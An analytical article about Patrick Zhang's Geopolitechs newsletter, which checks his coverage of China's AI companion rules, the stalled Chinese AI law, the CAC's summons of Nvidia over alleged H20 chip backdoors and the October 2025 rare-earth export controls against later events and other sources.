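# Geopolitechs: Patrick Zhang's newsletter on Chinese technology policy

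## Who writes Geopolitechs and how it works

Geopolitechs is an English-language newsletter about Chinese technology policy. Patrick Zhang, a former lawyer and negotiator at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, publishes it on Substack, a platform for email newsletters. He covers China's rules on data and artificial intelligence, its semiconductor industry, and its technology and trade conflict with the United States.

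Most of the newsletter is Chinese material translated into English, such as new rules, ministry statements, speeches by chip executives and articles by law professors. Zhang usually adds a comment on where the material comes from or what he thinks of it. Chinese ministries publish most of their rules only in Chinese, so foreign companies' lawyers and researchers who do not read the language depend on whoever translates the rules first. Law firms, university projects and a handful of newsletters like this one do some of that work.

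### Patrick Zhang

Nearly everything public about Zhang's career comes from Zhang himself. In *About Geotechnopolitics*, which uses an earlier name of the newsletter, he writes that he worked for the Foreign Ministry for 11 years, nearly five of them at Chinese missions abroad. He was a legal adviser on United Nations affairs at headquarters in Beijing from 2015 to 2018. He then led China's international negotiations on rules for cyberspace, as a director, until 2021. These dates are consistent with the 11 years if he joined in about 2010 and served abroad first.

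The English title "director" probably overstates Zhang's rank. Chinese ministries usually give it to the head of a division, who ranks below a director-general, so he most likely ran the negotiating work under more senior officials. The subject also differed from what he mostly writes about now. Talks on rules for cyberspace deal with what one state may do to another's networks and how far existing international law applies there, not with what a chatbot company must file with its regulator. None of the posts he describes was at the agencies that write China's AI or export-control rules.

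Zhang now works as a strategic analyst at a global technology company that he does not name, so readers cannot tell when a post touches on its business. He also holds the CIPP/E, a professional certificate in European data-protection law. He describes the newsletter as a personal project that expresses only his own views, and says his current and past employers take no position on the issues he raises.

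Zhang's about page lists his fellowships twice, and the lists differ. The main text says he is a non-resident senior fellow at the Shanghai Association of Artificial Intelligence and Social Development (SAASD), a think tank on AI governance. It also says he is a fellow of the Digital Economy and Law Innovation Research Center, which studies digital regulation at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. A short profile line lower down includes SAASD but not the UIBE center. It adds the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign-policy institute with ties to the city government, and the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), which ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, describes as a leading non-governmental think tank in Beijing. The page is undated, but the profile line is probably newer because the main text still uses the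 newsletter's old name.

The one outside account of Zhang's career comes from Zichen Wang, who founded the China newsletter Pekingnology. His recommendation of Geopolitechs there describes Zhang's years at the ministry in almost the same words as Zhang's own page, so it adds little. As of July 2025, Wang also worked at the CCG.

### The first posts and the two names

The earliest known Geopolitechs post dates from January 2024, though posts from 2023 may exist. It is titled *China and the US can compete in data and semiconductors in a cooperative way* and is the last of 85 titles in the newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2024, which lists the newest first. Zhang mentions in it that Liu Jianchao, then head of the Communist Party's International Department, had visited the United States that month, and Liu made the trip in January 2024. The next post is about a tour of China by Jensen Huang, the chief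 executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Fortune (2024) reported the tour on 22 January.

That first post reads like remarks to a meeting (Zhang refers to the "people in this meeting room"), and it is more openly argumentative than most of his later posts. On data, Zhang proposes that the two governments agree on a narrow category that matters to national security, starting from "sensitive personal data" in American law and "important data" in Chinese law. Each country would keep that category at home and let all other data cross the border. He thinks the current laws are too vague and too broad, especially China's. On chips, he accepts that keeping the most advanced ones out of China might serve American security, but he sees no benefit in restricting older chips or the tools that make them. He is equally critical of Beijing's countermeasures, which he thinks only show that China has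 retaliated, without Beijing knowing whether they do any harm. He also mistakenly says that the Biden–Xi summit that set up the two countries' AI dialogue took place in Los Angeles, when it was held near San Francisco.

Data was the main subject early on. Six of the first 14 titles concern data security or the export of data from China, on which foreign companies were then waiting for new rules. By the end of the year, much of the newsletter was about AI models and chips. Zhang published two posts in the last days of December 2024 on DeepSeek-V3, a cheap and capable Chinese language model, about a month before DeepSeek's next model set off a fall in American technology shares.

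The newsletter changed its name from Geotechnopolitics to Geopolitechs on an unknown date. Its archive page already had the new name in early May 2025. The about page uses the old name in its heading and main text and the new name in the invitation to subscribe.

### What the posts look like

The most substantial posts pair a translated rule with commentary. One example is *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, on a draft regulation of 27 December 2025 for chatbots that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Zhang goes through the draft in numbered points, from who it covers to how regulators would enforce it. He then summarises an official explanation by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, compares the draft with American and European law, and gives an unofficial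 English translation of each article. The Geopolitechs brief on the "AI+" plan, the Chinese cabinet's programme for spreading AI through the economy, has a shorter version of this layout, with a summary followed by the official text in English.

This layout lets readers check the summary against the articles, which is worth doing because Zhang mixes his own judgments into the summary. The title of the companion post also suggests that the work is done quickly. The name of the regulation differs between the commentary ("Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services") and the translation below it ("Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interactive Services"). Both are fair translations of the Chinese, but anyone searching for the rule in English has to try several names.

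News explainers are shorter. According to the Geopolitechs archive, those from April 2025 covered Huawei's Ascend 920 AI chip, the effect of the tariff war on China's semiconductor market, and a position paper on military AI that China submitted to the United Nations.

In a third kind of post, Zhang shares someone else's argument. He introduced an article by Cui Fan, a trade scholar at UIBE, with the words "Today I'm sharing", and did much the same for the law professor Zhang Linghan on labelling AI-generated content. Sometimes the author is an official or a state outlet. *Chinese state media: why did Nvidia CEO visit China?* presents an English version of a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a Weibo account that presents itself as a woman reporter with a doctorate in economics. Zhang first tells readers that the state broadcaster CCTV has admitted to owning the account. He adds nothing after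 the commentary, which concludes that having the best technology does not guarantee the most influence, so a reader who skips the opening lines could easily take the argument for his own. In *China's Top Cyber Diplomat Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations*, he relayed the same outlet's interview with Wang Lei, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, a field in which Zhang used to work.

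Zhang also reports on events. An April 2025 post covers a meeting of the China Public Diplomacy Association on the "international significance" of Chinese AI. In January 2026 he wrote up two panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos, one on the AI+ plan and one on US-China relations.

### How often it appears

Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists only free issues in its entry *Geopolitechs* and gives the frequency as daily. The first part seems right, but a daily schedule does not fit the directory's own count of 215 issues. The entry has no date, but it describes a post about Huang's visit to a Shanghai food market on 24 January 2026 as "a month ago", which puts the entry in late February 2026. Subtracting the 85 posts of 2024 leaves about 130 for the following 14 months, or a little over nine a month. This agrees with the archive page, which shows nine for April 2025.

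Two posts a week is a fair expectation, then, though not a steady two. Zhang published twice on 9 April 2025, in the middle of the tariff exchange between Washington and Beijing. When Reletter compiled its entry, on the other hand, his newest post was 24 days old. (Chinese New Year fell in the gap.)

There is little evidence for the rest of 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, a compliance brief on the final version of the AI companion rules, carries the tag "Geopolitechs Confirmed", which suggests that Zhang was still posting in April. The brief is weak evidence, because the site still displays placeholder contact details from its web template and the brief's opening sentence omits the lead agency from its list of the agencies that issued the rules.

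### Who makes the rules he writes about

Zhang assumes readers have some knowledge of how China makes rules. The legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws, often through its Standing Committee, and these laws can be very general. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that requires the state to support innovation and strengthen safety supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

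The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the legislature, issues regulations and submits draft laws to it. Each body publishes its own yearly legislative plan, and the plans do not always match. For example, the Trademark Law is in the Standing Committee's plan but not in the cabinet's plan of 11 May 2026, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. Listing a bill in a plan states an intention, and the bill can stay there for years before anyone outside government sees a text.

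Ministries and agencies under the State Council set most of the detailed duties. For AI, the main one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which writes and enforces most of the binding rules, often with other agencies. Under Article 4 of the companion draft, in Zhang's translation, the CAC is in charge of overall planning and coordination, while other departments supervise their own fields. The same division applies at local level.

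The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, and trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties. It also reviews company takeovers. Caixin's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported that the ministry would assess whether the purchase of Manus by Meta, the American owner of Facebook, complied with Chinese law on technology exports and outbound investment. MOFCOM shares the security review of foreign investment with the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). That review can end in an order to unwind a deal, according to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*.

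Article 1 of the companion draft names the laws and regulations on which the CAC bases it, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 2, any law or cabinet regulation that provides otherwise prevails. Although the draft is titled "Interim Measures", its rules, once in force, bind companies like any other departmental rule. Many of the other documents Zhang covers do not bind anyone directly. Those from 2024 include an AI safety governance framework, a "self-discipline initiative" for the generative AI industry and a national standard on the safety of generative AI services. Companies may follow such documents anyway. Zhang writes that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China follow the national standard in how they use customers' data for training.

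A CAC rule normally begins as a draft for public comment. In the companion case, the agency took comments for 30 days, from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It then revised the text out of public view. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the CAC issued the final version on 10 April jointly with the NDRC and the departments for industry, policing and market regulation, and the rules took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the comment period opened. Other drafts take far longer. The CAC published a draft regulation on network data in November 2021, and the State Council issued the final one only in September 2024. In his headline on the final text, Zhang said it had dropped provisions allowing the government to access technology companies' data. MOFCOM can issue export controls without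 consultation and make them binding on exporters from the day of publication.

Changes between a draft and the final text can matter a great deal. In February 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft rules on AI companions might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots, and that their scope would largely determine how burdensome they became. Zhang's December 2025 post translates that draft, not the later text that companies have had to follow since July.

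## Explaining Chinese AI rules: AI companions and the proposed AI law

Zhang's December 2025 post on the AI companion rules is the easiest of his longer pieces to check, because the CAC's Chinese draft and the final regulation are both public. The final regulation changed most of the provisions he objected to, though not always as he wanted.

### What the draft required

The draft covered AI services that simulate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating, and that engage people in "emotional interaction" through text, images, sound or video. It applied to services for the public in mainland China. The Geopolitechs post explains that this excludes tools a company uses only in-house and products for users abroad. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), in *A Quick Review of the Draft Interim Measures on Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun,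 think the wording can also cover providers outside China who serve users inside it. Zhang does not mention this, though it matters more to foreign companies than these exclusions do.

The draft's list of banned activities starts with content that Chinese internet rules have long prohibited, such as threats to national security, obscenity and gambling. The newer items concern harm to users. The draft would bar providers from encouraging suicide, manipulating users' emotions, making false promises that seriously affect their behaviour, or setting "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. It would also bar them from designing companions with the goal of addicting users or replacing human company.

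The draft required providers to do more as the danger to a user grew. They had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If they saw a high risk to someone's life, health or property, they had to send soothing messages, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional assistance. If a user explicitly talked of killing or harming themselves, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Zhang describes the human takeover without comment, although it was one of the draft's more unusual requirements. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's worry that things could get worse if a stranger suddenly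 joined a conversation that had felt private.

Providers had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, through a pop-up or similar prompt. They could not train models on users' conversations or sensitive personal information without separate consent, given specifically for that use.

Zhang also relays the official case for these rules from the government researcher Li Qiangzhi. Li names three kinds of risk: companion services hold people's most intimate thoughts, which could leak; they can foster irrational dependence and social withdrawal; and weak age checks and content filters can endanger vulnerable users. His examples are the lawsuits in the United States over teenagers' suicidal behaviour and the chatbot platform Character.AI, and the Italian data-protection authority's penalties against the companion app Replika. Li also points out that the government's AI+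 plan calls for more companion AI, so the rules were not meant to close the industry down.

The post clearly attributes these arguments to Li throughout. Zhang does not dispute them. His objections are about what compliance would cost companies and what rights users, especially teenagers, would have.

### Zhang's objections

Zhang mainly objects to the draft's rule on training data. Under China's national standard for generative AI, a company may train on users' conversations by default as long as it lets them opt out. The draft instead required users' specific consent first. Zhang expects few to give it, which would make the data "almost impossible to obtain". Since good training data is already scarce and real conversations are among the most useful material for improving a model, he concludes that the rule could make Chinese products less competitive.

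The first part of this is solid. Singer and Sheehan read the draft the same way two months later and also thought the switch would be a major blow to companies. But the step from "users must agree" to "almost no data" is a guess, because Zhang gives no figures for how many people agree when an app asks them. Someone who talks to a virtual companion every evening may well agree, particularly if the companion asks.

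He also objects that the draft never defines "emotional interaction". Virtual boyfriends and girlfriends clearly count, but a language tutor might not, and Zhang finds even ordinary text chatbots ambiguous. He suggests looking at the purpose of the interaction, the intention behind the design and the depth of the relationship. He adds that future marketplaces for AI agents might give emotional-interaction products a separate label. Jia and Long also thought the term might need clarifying.

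Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose these duties on every chatbot. They reported one way to decide which should be covered, from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards. Under Hong's approach, a dialogue is an emotional interaction if it meets any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". An engineer could at least try to test for these, but it is hard to see how one would test for "depth of the relationship".

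Zhang summarizes the draft's definition less carefully than he criticizes it. He writes that the rules target systems that "deliberately" act like humans, and that a virtual pet would count only if it offered "ongoing" emotional interaction, but neither word is in the definition. In December, "ongoing" was his own inference, though the final text later added almost exactly that condition.

The most personal objection is that the draft let guardians have a minor's past conversations deleted and had no procedure for a child who objected. Zhang imagines a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years. A parent decides that the child is addicted, emails the platform, and the whole history disappears. He accepts that parents often need to step in, but asks how the law would respect a teenager's personality rights and decisions about personal data. I think most readers would take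 this objection seriously, whatever they think of AI companions.

Zhang's legal reasoning about the example is weaker, and he overstates what was a real burden. He says that a company collecting a 16-year-old's data in minor mode would need separate consent from both the child and the guardian. His own translation of Article 14 requires the guardian's separate consent only when the company passes such data to a third party. Article 12 requires a guardian's explicit consent before a minor uses an emotional companionship service, but that consent covers the service, not each use of the data.

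### Checking the translation and the numbers

The translated articles are more accurate than the commentary. Article 15 on training data and Article 17 on the two-hour reminder match the Chinese in the CAC's consultation notice (2025). Article 21 has a small error. In the translation, providers are to send security assessments to the provincial regulator at their "place of registration", but the Chinese (属地) refers only to the local regulator. The difference might matter to a company registered in one province and operating in another.

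Under Article 21, reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users is one of several events that trigger a security assessment. Launching a companion service is another, so a start-up with no users yet would already need one. The German technology site heise, in *China wants to strictly regulate anthropomorphic AI*, wrongly reported the user figures as the threshold for the rules to apply at all, but the definition in Article 2 has no minimum size. heise also incorrectly described the two-hour reminder as a mandatory break. Zhang makes neither mistake, but his summary omits the user figures, which appear only in the translation below it.

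His comparison with foreign law is uneven. He correctly says that California requires break reminders every three hours only for users whom the company knows to be minors, a limit that Singer and Sheehan leave out. But he says the EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in toys, whereas the Act's ban covers workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

### What survived in the final measures

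The final text of April 2026 kept the basic design and changed many of the details.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that offers emotional interaction | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, work, study and similar tools are exempt if they do not offer it |
| Training on user data | Separate consent for all interaction data and sensitive personal information | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
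| Minors | Guardian's explicit consent for companionship services | No virtual relatives or partners for anyone under 18; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Deleting a minor's chats | Guardians may demand it | No such provision; users may copy or delete their own data |
| Suicide or self-harm | Human takeover, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Intervention and contact, with no human takeover |
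| Two hours of use | Reminder to stop for a while | Reminder to watch the time |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | No such ban |
| User thresholds | Trigger a security assessment | Unchanged |

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* lists six changes in the new text and includes another full translation. The list omits the change to the training data provision, which Zhang had called a core challenge for the industry. His translation of Article 16 does have the narrower wording, as does City-Yuwa Partners' Japanese translation of the final measures (2026). Singer and Sheehan had identified this clause as a prime candidate for softening. Anyone who read only Zhang's two summaries would still think companies needed separate consent for every conversation they trained on.

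The change is easy to miss. Another Han Kun commentary, *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction* (Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues, 2026), also describes the consent rule in general terms and warns that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. That warning may still be right for companion apps. Users tell these apps about their health and beliefs, which Chinese law treats as sensitive, so a provider must either separate those messages from the rest or ask every user for consent.

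The revised measures drop the guardian's right to delete a minor's chats, but they also ban providers from offering virtual companions to any minor, so the 16-year-old in Zhang's example could no longer have one. Zhang calls this ban the sharpest red line in the document. He had thought the teenager's loss very hard to accept when one parent caused it, but he does not return to the example when he discusses the ban.

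Other parts of the follow-up post look hurried. It names four ministries as the issuers and omits the CAC, which led the work. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) correctly lists the CAC and four other departments. Article 23 contains one untranslated Chinese word. In Article 18, the English has a reminder after more than two hours of use, while City-Yuwa has one every two hours. Zhang also presents life-cycle responsibility, ethics review and app-store checks as signs of a new, more systematic approach, although the draft already contained all three.

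He is right that the final text added fines, but they are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. For a large company, an order to stop the service is a much greater threat.

The word "continuous" only partly answers Patrick Zhang's question about scope. Duan and colleagues treat it as the key test for separating one-off customer-service chats from long-term companionship. Zhang Ying (2026), in *From "Functional Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, doubts that sorting services by type can work when people also become emotionally dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. There is still good reason to look at the whole relationship, because each message can be lawful while the conversation as a whole amounts to manipulation, as Chen Zihan (2026) argues in *Extending the Norms of AI Governance*, a commentary in the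 newspaper Legal Daily. An official at China's electronics standards institute was still calling for supporting standards on the day the rules took effect, according to Guo Qian (2026) in *New Rules on Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*.

Some large companies did not wait for them. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent's Yuanbao app removed its companion chatbots on 30 June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen scheduled their removals for 15 July, the day the measures took effect. All three are general-purpose assistants, but the rules applied to them because of the characters that users had built on their platforms. This is close to the marketplace problem that Zhang had raised as a matter for the future.

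### The AI law that has not arrived

Jia and Long point out that the CAC had to base the companion draft on laws about data, cybersecurity and other subjects because China has no general AI law. Zhang wrote about the prospects of one in *China's AI Law* in June 2025. The article opens with a front-page Legal Daily report from 17 June that several deputies to the National People's Congress had proposed drafting such a law.

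Zhang's wording matters because deputies can propose laws without the leadership having decided to pass them. The report was therefore a sign of interest but a weak guide to timing. BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* presented the same kind of news as a proposal by the legislature itself. It also treated the law's inclusion in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan as early momentum, but the plan listed the law only as a preparatory item.

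The State Council's own plan for the year, published a month earlier on 14 May 2025, was a better guide. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not moved up the list of priorities.

By then the law had already been slow to arrive. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, recounts that the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon released its own draft. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, by the law firm Akin, then reported that the State Council would send a draft to the legislature in 2024. Akin found no public text of that draft, only another proposal by legal institutes and universities. Foreign readers can easily mistake such proposals for government bills. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*,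 from a Georgetown University research centre, is an English translation of one such proposal, and only the subtitle and introduction make clear that scholars wrote the draft.

The legislature then took a smaller step with the AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law, which Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) announced that October. The legal directory Chambers describes a wider turn away from a single AI law and towards the existing legal system.

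The State Council's plan of May 2026 includes no AI law among the 14 draft laws due to go to the legislature or the 28 in preparation, according to the full translation by China IP Law Update. In the preface, the State Council does promise to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. "Comprehensive legislation" could mean one law, or a set of laws and regulations that together cover the field. The State Council also promises rules on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, which fits the second reading better.

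The plan leaves room for other urgent projects, so a bill could still appear without being on either list. There is no sign of an official draft so far. The CAC has a more definite task under the same plan. It is to work with two other ministries to revise the general regulation on internet information services, one of the texts on which it based its draft rules on AI companions.

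## Covering the chip and trade conflict: Nvidia's summons and the rare earth controls

The trade conflict with the United States moves much faster than AI rulemaking. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia and announced it the same day, and in October MOFCOM published six sets of export controls at once. Zhang wrote about both within days. Later events make it possible to check his explanations and a forecast he made in the Nvidia case.

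### The accusation against the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China in late 2023, weak enough to comply with the American export controls of the time. It has 15 to 30% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 but brought in 80% of the company's revenue in China, according to 德正 (2025), who writes for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July, the CAC called Nvidia in to explain "backdoors" in the chip, hidden ways for an outsider to control it or take data from it.

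Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement, which contained no technical evidence. The agency pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". In the translation by Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the chips "have" this technology. Zhang's version is closer to the Chinese, and the difference matters because Nvidia could know how to build a remote shutdown switch without having put one in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

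Zhang found the American proposals the most interesting part of the affair. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". The Senate text of the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) goes further. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification in advanced chips before export. The department would also have to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which is the closest the bill comes to remote shutdown. Zhang mentions only the location checks and omits this second provision, which best explains the CAC's other worry, remote shutdown.

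He also says "the US Congress introduced" the bill in March 2025, but Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May, and the House version followed on 15 May. The wording also makes a proposal by a few members sound like an act of the whole legislature. Zhang had avoided this mistake a month earlier when he wrote about China's AI law.

### What a summons can lead to

The post is much more careful with Chinese law. Zhang explains that a summons is not normally a penalty, and quotes the articles in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law that allow regulators to issue one. Each lets them call in a company when they find a significant risk and require it to fix the problem. If the company then refuses to deal with security flaws in its products, or the flaws cause harm, the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000 at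 most). Responsible managers can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

Zhang treats 500,000 yuan as the most Nvidia could have to pay under all three laws, but the figure comes from the Cybersecurity Law alone. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover in serious cases. The higher limit probably made little difference to Nvidia, which does not normally handle the personal data that customers process on its chips. Zhang also does not address whether the articles he quotes apply to Nvidia. Two of them allow regulators to summon a "network operator" or a "personal information processor", and a foreign chip supplier is not obviously either. Only the Data Security Law article covers organizations in general.

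For Nvidia, a fine of this size was trivial. Zhang thought the real danger was a cybersecurity review, a national-security examination that can force operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, to stop buying a product. He cites as precedent the American memory-chip maker Micron, which the CAC began reviewing on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May had failed. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and private companies became wary too, though they were free to keep buying. Zhang names Intel as the second American company "hit hard" by the review system. This is an exaggeration, since by his own account a cybersecurity association had called for a review of Intel but the government had not acted.

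He describes two ways a review can start. Internet platforms with data on more than a million users must apply for one before listing abroad, and the government can open one itself with approval from the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. He omits a third way in the rules. Infrastructure operators must report planned purchases that might affect national security, which could matter more to a chip supplier than the rule on foreign listings.

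Because relations were improving during the trade talks, Zhang gave Nvidia "a decent chance" of convincing the CAC. But he thought a formal review was likely if Washington kept pushing location checks and Nvidia failed to persuade the agency. He also warned that the news alone might damage the H20's prospects.

Others paid less attention to the legal procedure. In *For Nvidia*, a note based on advice to clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, Chen wrote that the summons was probably a political signal to a domestic audience.

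### What happened to Nvidia's sales

On 8 August, MLex (2025) reported that an outlet tied to the CAC had published an analysis of the risks of Nvidia's H20 chip and called for stronger checks on imported chips. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been sending companies notices over the past few weeks against using the H20, especially for government work. Some of those notices may have gone out before Nvidia could submit its explanation.

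*China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's chips had to undergo a "security review". Readers of Zhang's post would know to ask whether this meant the formal procedure or only questions from officials. The CAC is not known to have opened a formal review of Nvidia.

By October, customs officers were inspecting shipments of the H20 and another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX 6000D, and officials had told some buyers to pause orders, according to BTW Media. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. Beijing hesitated again. Trivium China (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators might make buyers explain why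 they could not use Chinese chips. In January, Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026) cited a Reuters report of an order to stop the chips at the border. Later in 2026, China quietly allowed its largest technology companies to buy some. MERICS, a German research institute on China, thought this showed that the companies still needed Nvidia to keep up.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

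Zhang was right that the H20 was in trouble, but mostly wrong about how the trouble would come. He expected the outcome to depend on whether Nvidia could satisfy the CAC, but Beijing used private guidance and customs checks, which have no published procedure for a lawyer to explain. It also applied them to a different chip, the H200, which suggests that the H20's supposed backdoors were not the main issue. According to AsiaOne, Beijing restricts the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. Zhang's post contained signs of this motive. He quoted a Ministry of State Security warning from 21 July that recommended Chinese chips for people in sensitive jobs. He also described growing scepticism about the H20 after American officials publicly called it outdated and said its sale would hold back Huawei.

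The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and negotiators are considering it for the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

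The newer version of the bill is less intrusive than the one Zhang wrote about. The Commerce Department could accept inspections or company attestations instead of a signal from the chip, so the law might not require any tracking function. Still, the CAC's claim that the technology is mature looks more plausible than it did in 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could build the tracking, though this is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

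### The controls of 9 October 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are essential for the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, and on 9 October, the first working day after the National Day holiday, it greatly expanded its controls.

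Geopolitechs listed seven announcements in a long post a day or more later. Two law firm publications, Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) and CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, list six. Both counts are correct because Zhang's seventh item is a sanction, not an export control. It added 14 foreign entities to China's Unreliable Entity List, a trade blacklist. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* also includes this notice.

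| Announcement | What it covers | Original start date |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Superhard materials, including synthetic diamond | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 56 | Equipment and raw materials for rare earth production | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 58 | Lithium batteries, battery materials and related equipment | 8 November 2025 |
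| No. 61 | Rare earth items outside China, including some made abroad | 9 October for Chinese-made items; 1 December 2025 for foreign-made ones |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining and processing rare earths and making magnets | 9 October 2025 |
| Unreliable Entity List No. 10 | 14 foreign entities, mostly defence companies, and the chip-analysis firm TechInsights | 9 October 2025 |

Announcement 61 caused the most alarm because it applied to trade between other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and sputtering targets (materials for depositing thin films on chips) if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A €100 magnet made in Germany would be covered if it contained ten cents' worth of these rare earths. Products made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology would also need a licence, regardless of how much Chinese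 material they contained.

Zhang matches each part of this rule to the American regulation it resembles. The United States claims control over foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of American components (the "de minimis" rule) or are made with American technology (the foreign direct product rule). He also points out that China copied the "50% rule" Washington issued on 29 September, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they own. Jones Day and Mayer Brown make the same comparisons.

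Zhang says that the Chinese rule "closely mirrors" the American one, but he doesn't give the American threshold, which is usually 25%, or 10% for some destinations. China's was 0.1%, at least a hundred times lower. Mayer Brown calls this notably low and adds that the Chinese controls cover many commercial goods regardless of any security use. It also explains that the list includes parts and assemblies containing the magnets, so an electric motor could count. Zhang's summary of the list mentions only metals, magnets and target materials.

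He is less consistent on whether this was new. He calls Announcement 61 the "first practical implementation" of the underlying regulation in his list, but later writes that China had already used its version of the foreign direct product rule. He cites South Korean media reports that Beijing wrote to manufacturers in April, telling them not to send equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to American military contractors. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls October the first use, and a legal commentary on Mondaq agrees. If the Korean reports are right, China had applied the idea privately before it published a general rule, a useful point that neither law firm mentions.

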